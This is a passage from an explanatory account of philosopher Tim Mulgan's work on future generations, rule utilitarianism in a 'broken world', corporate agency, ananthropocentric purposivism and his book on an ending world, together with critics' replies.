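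A movable threshold makes it harder to say what is wrong with leaving people a broken world. Those people might be doing well enough by their own lower standard, so the generation that impoverished them might seem to have done little wrong. A utilitarian can reply that their lives are worse than those they or others could have had, whatever they regard as enough. But this reply relies on comparing amounts of well-being, and Mulgan introduced the threshold partly to limit how far such comparisons determine what we may do.

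### Free speech and democracy

The professor is puzzled that affluent societies let climate sceptics spread "dangerous falsehoods" even after the evidence had become overwhelming. John Stuart Mill had defended free expression in *On Liberty* partly because he expected it to lead people towards true and useful opinions, but in the professor's history it did not do so in time. The professor admits that censorship might have been no better, because the sceptics could have used it to suppress the evidence.

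Scarcity threatens other liberties too. Mulgan pointed out in 2010 that when food is scarce, any inefficiency in growing it causes deaths, and so does any work spent on luxuries. He thought it extremely unlikely that freedom always produces the most food, even if free economies are generally more efficient. People in a broken world would have to decide how much liberty to give up for survival, a choice that people in favourable conditions never face.

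In the lectures on democracy, the professor and students are shocked that affluent people could vote without considering how their decisions would affect later generations. The professor recalls that many affluent people believed they held the earth's resources in trust for their descendants, but did not apply this idea to their collective decisions. Alfred Archer (2012), who reviewed the book for *Philosophy Now*, took Mulgan to be exposing a contradiction in how democrats insist on giving every living person a say but give no weight to the people who will live longest with the results. Archer thought this raised the question of whether democracy today undermines democracy later.

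Nathanson found it hard not to see democracies as seriously defective, given that they had helped to bring the catastrophe about. That is a reason to reform democracy, but a case for replacing it would need evidence that other forms of government do better. Mulgan had written a year earlier that flexible liberal democratic institutions would be more useful to future people than inflexible despotic ones.

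### Why utilitarianism adapts best

Utilitarians do better than their rivals in the lectures because they already count everybody's well-being equally and aren't committed to a particular list of rights. A theory built around guaranteed rights is much less useful in a broken world, where nobody can honour the guarantees. Utilitarians can still ask which of the available arrangements would make people's lives go best, even if none would meet everyone's needs.

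Three students disagree about what this means for rule utilitarianism, the version of rule consequentialism that counts only well-being. Some affluent philosophers had used the theory to justify the common-sense morality of their day. The student who defends the theory rejects that use, arguing that if the best rules are those with the best results when people learn them, a drastic change in conditions will change the rules. Nathanson stressed that neither Mulgan nor the professor settles the dispute and that the book does not endorse utilitarianism.

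Mulgan was less neutral when he wrote as himself. In 2010 he argued that only an impartial morality like utilitarianism could help us think clearly about dangerous climate change. His University of St Andrews profile contains the stronger claim that individual rights and national boundaries become untenable in a broken world. He had previously defended individual rights as barriers against excessive moral demands. The justification was always that people live better with these barriers, so a utilitarian must reconsider them when this stops being true. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had called utilitarian thinking the product of a corrupt mind, because utilitarians are willing to consider terrible acts. Mulgan replied that this willingness is a necessary virtue in a world where people have no acceptable options.

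Adaptability counts in a theory's favour only if its new verdicts are correct, and how we could check them is unclear. According to PhilPeople, Mulgan argued in *Theory and Intuition in a Broken World* (2015) that our intuitions about possible futures are much less reliable than those about familiar situations. He considered more complicated versions of two famous cases, of a kind that might arise in a damaged future. In Peter Singer's pond case, a passer-by can save a drowning child with little sacrifice. In Judith Thomson's trolley case, a bystander can divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five.

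If Mulgan is right, our horror at the survival lottery is weak evidence against it. But the same doubt weakens the case for his own theory. He based *Future People* on intuitions he called decisive, including one about what the present generation may do to later ones. He can probably keep that one, since it concerns our own conduct and is about as secure as any we have. He is less justified in relying on intuitions about which moral code would suit a world unlike ours, and would have to rely more on predictions of each code's effects there.

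### How philosophers received the book

Nathanson called the book extraordinary and said it left him with a much more vivid sense of the people who will come after us. He noted that Mulgan says little directly about how we ought to treat them, though readers might expect this to be the main subject. Archer found the book accessible and even funny, but doubted it was the best introduction for someone with no knowledge of the theories. He recommended it to readers who already knew something about them.

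Laura Valentini (2013) reviewed the book in *Mind*, a leading philosophy journal. *Philosophy and Public Issues* published a symposium on moral and political philosophy for a broken world, and Mulgan responded in *Replies to Critics* (2014). In November 2016 he gave the opening lecture at a three-day conference on the book in Munich. The MCMP's programme for *Ethics for a Broken World* (2016) included papers on reproductive morality in a broken world, rules for preventing disasters, and whether future people should bear the consequences of our misuse of freedom.

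### Four possible futures

Mulgan soon applied the method to other futures. He presented *Ethics for Possible Futures* (2013) as a talk to the Aristotelian Society in London and published it in the society's *Proceedings* the following year. He described four:

- a broken future, in which our affluent way of life is no longer available
- a virtual future, in which people spend their whole lives in Nozick's experience machine
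- a digital future, in which unconscious digital beings have replaced humans
- a theological future, in which someone has proved that God exists

The broken future tests ideas of justice and rights that presuppose plenty, while the virtual future tests theories of well-being. Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and expected most of us to refuse to enter it for life. Many philosophers conclude from this that a good life requires more than pleasant experiences. But refusing is easier when the real world is attractive, and people who had always lived in the machine would have no other life to return to. The case is also awkward for Mulgan's own distinction between needs and goals. The machine could make its users feel that they had reached their goals, but on his theory a goal improves a person's life only if she achieves it through her own activity.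 Whether she can do so inside a simulation depends on how much of what happens there is her doing.

The digital future tests the link between value and consciousness. Its inhabitants might write books and run an efficient economy without experiencing anything. If well-being requires experience, a utilitarian must judge that this world contains no well-being, however much its inhabitants achieve. Someone who thinks that knowledge or achievement is good in itself might disagree. The theological future raises the question of whether values depend on something beyond human beings, which Mulgan pursued in his 2015 book on cosmic purpose.

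He thought all these futures made ethics between generations more important. They would also require different kinds of moral education, because a code that helps people share scarce water might be of little use to people deciding whether to enter a machine.

### A new utilitarianism

In *How should utilitarians think about the future?* (2017), Mulgan argued that existing forms of rule utilitarianism did not accommodate the distant future. He proposed a version that centres on what moral code we should teach the next generation and could adapt to the full range of credible futures. He developed this approach in a chapter of his short book *Utilitarianism* (2019). The chapter's title describes the new theory as "Future-Oriented, Collective, Pessimistic".

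The case for looking to the future begins with the utilitarian commitment to using scarce resources where they will do most for well-being. Mulgan counted philosophers' attention among those resources, so moral theorists should work on the topics that matter most to future well-being, even if other puzzles interest them more. The theory is collective because responding to many future harms, including climate change, requires people to act together, and because a whole generation passes on a moral code. It is pessimistic because it drops the assumption that our descendants will be better off. For this pessimism, it is enough that a bad future is credible and that a code taught only for good times might fail in it.

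This version sets a harder test for a code than the one in *Future People*, since the code must work in worlds its teachers have never seen. Mulgan had argued in 2010 that a tried-and-tested code is surely better than one newly designed by philosophers, because long-standing rules contain knowledge about what makes lives go well. But people gained that knowledge in favourable conditions, so it is least useful in the futures he most wanted to prepare for. A code with separate instructions for every possible future, however, would be very hard to teach. The approach therefore depends largely on finding a few general habits, such as a readiness to revise old rights, that people can learn now and use in very different conditions.

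### Digital beings and corporate groups

Mulgan's interest in the digital future led him to artificial intelligence. In 2017 he listed a paper, "Moral Philosophy, Superintelligence, and the Singularity", as forthcoming. Superintelligence means an intelligence far beyond any human's, and the singularity is the runaway technological change it might cause. The selected recent publications on his St Andrews profile do not include the paper.

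In *Corporate Agency and Possible Futures*, published online in 2018 and in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2019, he turned to a related fear, of futures controlled by corporate groups with no regard for human beings. To help people avoid such futures, he wanted a theory of corporate agency that would still be useful to philosophers in a broken or digital future. He called this quality temporal robustness.

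Philosophers disagree about whether a company can itself act and bear responsibility, or whether only its human members can. Mulgan defended what he called moralised extreme collectivism, the view that a group is a responsible agent and a full moral person if it reliably responds to moral reasons in the right way, and otherwise is not an agent at all. Mansell, Ferguson and colleagues write in *Rethinking Corporate Agency in Business, Philosophy and Law*, the introduction to the journal's special issue, that he gave business corporations' disproportionate contribution to climate change as an example of such unreliability.

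The condition gives people a principled reason to refuse moral status to the most dangerous groups. It also seems to excuse those groups, since a group that is not an agent cannot be blamed. Garrath Williams raised a similar worry in the same issue. If responsibility depends on the ability to respond to moral reasons, a company with second-rate executives and weak regulators is less responsible for its misdeeds than a well-run one. Mulgan could blame the people who own, manage or fail to regulate the company, but in a digital future there may be no people left.

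Another contributor, Jon Garthoff, argued that corporations have moral obligations, because they can deliberate and act as groups, but no moral standing, because they feel nothing. On this view, a polluting company could be held responsible without being a full moral person, which looks like the simpler solution for our own world. The view would do worse on Mulgan's test of temporal robustness, because the philosophers of a digital future would themselves be unconscious, and so would have duties but no moral standing.

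## Cosmic purpose and the end of humanity: the books of 2015 and 2024

In 2003, while teaching the existence of God in PHIL 100, a first-year metaphysics course at Auckland, Mulgan began to wonder how much a proof of God's existence would tell us. He later told the University of Auckland that, as he took students through a quick succession of famous arguments on both sides, he noticed how little they would show even if they worked. Most of the arguments for God would show only that some kind of God exists, and the arguments against would show only that no God cares about us. That leaves room for a God, or some other source of purpose, to which human beings are irrelevant. In one of the possible futures Mulgan described in 2013, someone has proved that God exists.

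Mulgan developed this idea in *Purpose in the Universe* (2015) and named it ananthropocentric purposivism, or AP. "Ananthropocentric" means not centred on human beings. "The universe is about something, but it is not about us," he wrote in *What If God Is Just Not That Into You?*, an essay that summarises the book's argument.

### How AP differs from atheism and theism

The atheists Mulgan has in mind believe that the universe exists for no reason, and that values are either natural human phenomena that helped our ancestors to survive, or illusions. According to ananthropocentric purposivism (AP), human beings are still a cosmic accident, but the universe exists for a reason. That reason is also a source of objective values, which do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants.

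Mulgan's other opponents are benevolent theists. The philosopher Peter Forrest (2017), in *Review of Purpose in the Universe*, lists the three claims that define their position in the book:

- God loves each individual human being.
- Human beings are an essential part of God's plan for the cosmos.
- God created the cosmos partly because it would contain human beings.

AP denies all three. It also implies that God never became human, as Christians believe God did in Jesus.

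Mulgan kept the word "theism" out of AP's name because the purpose might not belong to a person. John Leslie, Nicholas Rescher and Mulgan's former supervisor Derek Parfit had explored a view called axiarchism, on which this world exists because it is good that it should. On this view, no creator decides to make the world because it would be good, and nothing causes it to exist. To make this less strange, axiarchists point out that many theists, when asked who made God, say that God exists because God is perfect, which also explains existence by goodness. AP is compatible with either a creator or an axiarchic purpose, though in the essay Mulgan writes of a God for simplicity.

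A cosmic purpose might have no bearing on how anyone should live. In her review of *Purpose in the Universe*, Stephanie Rennick (2017) explained that Mulgan therefore defended a stronger version of AP, which he called Normative AP. On this version, the purpose grounds objective values and gives humans reasons to act, whether or not they care about it.

### Arguments borrowed from both sides

Mulgan first argued against atheism, using arguments that theists have long relied on. These are based on the existence of something rather than nothing, the universe's friendliness to life, people's religious experiences and the binding force of moral norms. He thought these features were both unlikely and strikingly valuable, so we cannot easily dismiss them as brute facts. Science can explain how the world works but, in his view, not why there is such a world. Forrest noted that Mulgan gives mysticism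 more weight than many theists do, and treats mystics as moral experts who are more in tune with the cosmic purpose than the rest of us.

The argument from morality concerns obligations that require sacrifice. Mulgan held that benevolent theism explains these better than atheism does, but that AP explains them just as well as theism. A theist might answer that a loving God would also explain how we know right from wrong. Mulgan replied that if such a God existed, we would expect people to know more about morality than they do.

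He then argued against benevolent theism, beginning with the size and age of the universe. Intelligent life has probably arisen many times, and much of it is likely to be more advanced than we are, so it would be surprising if we were central to God's plan. The many incompatible religious beliefs people hold also count against a God who wants to be known.

His argument from suffering is more direct. Theists often say that God permits evil for some greater good, such as human freedom. Mulgan wanted an explanation of the suffering that actually occurs, including that of animals, and was not satisfied with a merely possible reason why God might allow it. He concluded that a benevolent God would have to let humans and other animals survive death. He found little support for such survival, except perhaps in a cycle of rebirth like those in Hindu and Buddhist thought. AP does not require an afterlife,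 because a God who is not interested in us has no need to compensate us.

The metaphysical case for AP needs arguments against both atheism and belief in a loving God, because rejecting only one of these views leaves the other open. Mulgan thought the universe was religiously ambiguous, meaning that reasonable people can interpret it in radically different ways. This would explain why two thousand years of argument have changed so few minds. In his University of St Andrews profile, he claims that metaphysics either supports AP or leaves the choice open, and that if the choice is open, moral judgements settle it in AP's favour. He thinks AP gives values a firmer basis than atheism can and accounts for the existence of evil better than theism does.

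Mulgan also argued that if every position requires a leap of faith, we should distrust the leaps that comfort us. Theists conclude that we matter, and atheists conclude that nothing does. He thought both conclusions were more comforting than AP, on which something matters but we don't. This is a good reason to ask why we resist AP, but it isn't evidence that AP is true. A God who enjoyed our suffering would be even more unsettling, and that doesn't make such a God more likely to exist.

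### Would a perfect God ignore us?

Forrest thought Mulgan had a good case against the second and third claims of benevolent theism but not against the first. God might love every individual who exists without having planned for human beings in particular, and Forrest argued that Christianity implies nothing more than this. He suggested that God starts with a good and beautiful plan of the kind AP describes, including unbreakable laws of nature. Once individuals exist, God comes to care about them and helps them in whatever ways those laws allow. Any explanation of suffering that works for AP would then also work for Forrest's theism.

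If he is right, AP loses much of its advantage over theism. But Forrest's God still chose the laws. God could tell a person who suffers under those laws that different laws would have produced someone else, much as Wilma could tell Pebbles that an earlier pill would have meant a different child. That defence works only for creatures whose lives are worth living. It doesn't cover an animal that is born, suffers and dies within hours, and Mulgan had emphasised animal suffering.

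Forrest also rejected what he called Mulgan's threshold principle, which says that things below a certain point on the objective scale of value have no cosmic significance. The principle would allow God to care about superior beings elsewhere but not about us. Forrest replied that people ignore slugs because human time and resources are limited, but that a God able to attend to every creature would have appropriate concern for them all, "even slugs". Mulgan's book contains a dialogue in which seven imaginary characters assess AP. Their names, such as Cosmo, Scaly and Mysty, refer to their starting points. Forrest proposed adding a character called Slug, who eats lettuce to the greater glory of God.

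The threshold matters because Mulgan describes the indifferent God as morally perfect. If our suffering is objectively bad, a morally perfect God seems to have a reason to prevent it. If it isn't, the cosmic purpose seems a poor foundation for Mulgan's ethics, which Forrest described as a utilitarianism that gives great weight to suffering. Mulgan answers that human well-being matters, though not on a cosmic scale, so we should care about one another even if God does not. He then has to explain where this lesser value comes from. If it comes from the cosmic purpose, God is ignoring something that God's own purpose makes valuable. If it comes from human life alone, atheists can appeal to it too, and AP offers them less than Mulgan claimed.

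### A reason to make sacrifices

Mulgan thought the deepest challenge to AP might be that the purposes of an indifferent God could make no practical difference to us. He answered that we would have an extra reason to investigate the purpose, through cosmology, evolutionary biology, mysticism or philosophy. We could also admire, contemplate or perhaps worship a God who took no notice of us. If we learned something about the cosmic values, we could change our priorities to match. For example, if God created this universe because a few simple mathematical laws produce great complexity, we would have a new reason to rank complex, ordered, imaginative work above frivolous pleasures. Since everyday moral life involves balancing goods against one another, even a small change in their relative importance could affect what we ought to do. Mulgan admitted that he had invented the converts in his dialogue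 because he hadn't yet converted anyone.

He connected this to his work on future generations through the problem of motivation. Even if a theory shows what we owe to future people, it may not move anyone to make the necessary sacrifices. His "tentative answer", which he gave the University of Auckland in 2022, was that without a human future we could not "link our own lives in meaningful ways to the purpose of the universe".

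This is puzzling at first, because according to AP human beings are irrelevant to that purpose. Presumably the link is that our descendants may come to understand the purpose much better than we do, so people who contribute to that inquiry now have a reason to want successors who will continue it. This would motivate them to preserve universities and observatories, but less clearly to leave enough drinking water for everyone. It would not motivate people who think the universe has no purpose.

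### Two hundred years left

Mulgan's answer assumes a long human future, but his next thought experiment does not. *From Brad to worse* (Mulgan 2022), whose title puns on Brad Hooker's first name, introduced a world in which humanity faces an extinction that is unavoidable and imminent but not immediate. In the book *Philosophy for an Ending World* (2024), he set the end two hundred years away.

The inhabitants cannot prevent the extinction, whereas prevention is the main concern of books on extinction risk such as Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. But the extinction is two hundred years away, which leaves time for seven or eight more generations. Unlike people facing a sudden catastrophe, the inhabitants must decide whether to create those generations and what to teach them.

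An ending world also differs from a broken one. People in a broken world cannot meet everyone's basic needs, but they can hope that humanity will continue and conditions will improve. People in an ending world might have plenty of food and water and still have no such hope. In a chapter also called *Philosophy for an Ending World* (2024), Mulgan argued that an ending world is a credible future as well as an interesting thought experiment.

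### Having children before the end

By 2019 Mulgan had dropped his presumption in favour of reproductive freedom, because humanity's survival might sometimes depend on unwanted births. That reason for limiting freedom does not apply in an ending world, where no number of births can save humanity. Yet in *From Brad to worse* he held that the ending world challenges rule consequentialists' commitment to procreative liberty, and asked whether a moderate, liberal consequentialism could survive there.

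Under the Flexible Lexical Rule from Mulgan's earlier work, parents must be reasonably sure that their child will be able to pursue worthwhile goals successfully within a community. That is doubtful for children born in the last few decades before humanity ends, who may grow old or die with nobody younger to help them and cannot pass on anything they achieve. The rule might therefore forbid people to have children for some time before the end. But if everyone stopped earlier, the last children would be born earlier and face many of the same problems.

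The total view has the opposite implication. If only a limited number of people can ever live, each happy life that people could have created but didn't is a loss of well-being that no later generation can make up. A rule consequentialist who holds this view has a reason to favour a code that encourages births while conditions are still good. Free choice might produce too few children in the first century and too many in the last. A stricter code could correct the timing, but only by interfering with decisions that Mulgan had once thought people should make for themselves.

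Some philosophers would reject the attempt to find the right number. David Benatar, whose work Mulgan cites in the chapter, argues that coming into existence is always a harm. He thinks it would be better for humanity to die out sooner rather than later, though he recognises that the last generations may suffer badly.

### Meaning without descendants

*Philosophy for an Ending World* consists of imaginary debates and lectures by philosophers in a world that is ending. The first debate is about pessimism and "the meaning of life in the face of oblivion", and the next is about religion after a cataclysm. The philosophers also discuss whether to put right historical injustices, how to design utopias and whether to escape into virtual realities.

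The question of meaning owes much to Samuel Scheffler, whose prerogative Mulgan had revised in his thesis. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler imagined learning that the earth will be destroyed thirty days after one's own death. He thought many people would lose interest in much of what they had valued, even though they would live just as long. Someone looking for a cure for cancer would have little reason to carry on if nobody would be alive to use it. Scheffler inferred that the survival of people we will never meet matters more to us than we realise.

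Mulgan also cites several replies to Scheffler. Harry Frankfurt noted that we enjoy music and friendship for their own sake, whether or not anyone comes after us. Mark Johnston compared Scheffler's view to a Ponzi scheme. If each generation's life has value only because the next generation's does, the whole series depends on a last generation whose life has none, and humanity will certainly have a last generation. In the ending world that generation is only two centuries away, which makes the objection urgent. The ending world also suggests an answer, since a person's projects could depend on a few later generations without depending on an endless series of them. A medical researcher in the first decade could still help people for nearly two hundred years, though one in the last decade could not.

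Mulgan asks whether we could equip our descendants to flourish in such a world, even if we cannot imagine flourishing there ourselves. He cites Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope*, which describes a similar difficulty faced by the Crow, a Native American people. The Crow had organised their lives around hunting and warfare, and once they were confined to a reservation, they could no longer act on their ideas of courage and success. Their chief, Plenty Coups, hoped they could find a new way to live well, although he did not yet have the concepts to describe it.

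Mulgan himself proposes that we launch projects lasting many generations to change our inherited traditions and values, so that they will still make sense at humanity's end. An early generation might, for instance, continue to honour discovery and construction while teaching its children to place more value on care, contemplation and bringing things to a good conclusion. Such projects give present people a way to help the last generation. But if we cannot imagine flourishing in the ending world, it is hard to know whether the values we hand on would help anyone to flourish there. Mulgan had already warned that our intuitions about unfamiliar futures are unreliable. Our despair and our optimism about the ending world are therefore both weak evidence about whether life there would be meaningful.

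Ananthropocentric purposivism might console the last generations. A cosmic purpose that never depended on human beings would not end with humanity, and the last people could contemplate it until they died. But this consolation weakens Mulgan's tentative answer to the problem of motivation. If the last people can connect their lives to the universe's purpose without successors, so can we, so it is less clear why we need the human future for that connection.

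His next two papers concern God more than the future. In *Anselm on THAT, THIS, and panpsychism*, Mulgan (2025) argued that if the God described by the medieval philosopher Anselm created the world, we are probably insignificant creatures in one of many worlds, and in ours mind is a basic feature of matter. In *Why philosophers should read Paradise Lost*, Mulgan (2026) interpreted Milton's poem as a defence of God's goodness, in which God gives perfect creatures the freedom to do evil and Satan falls because he refuses to believe that God is God.
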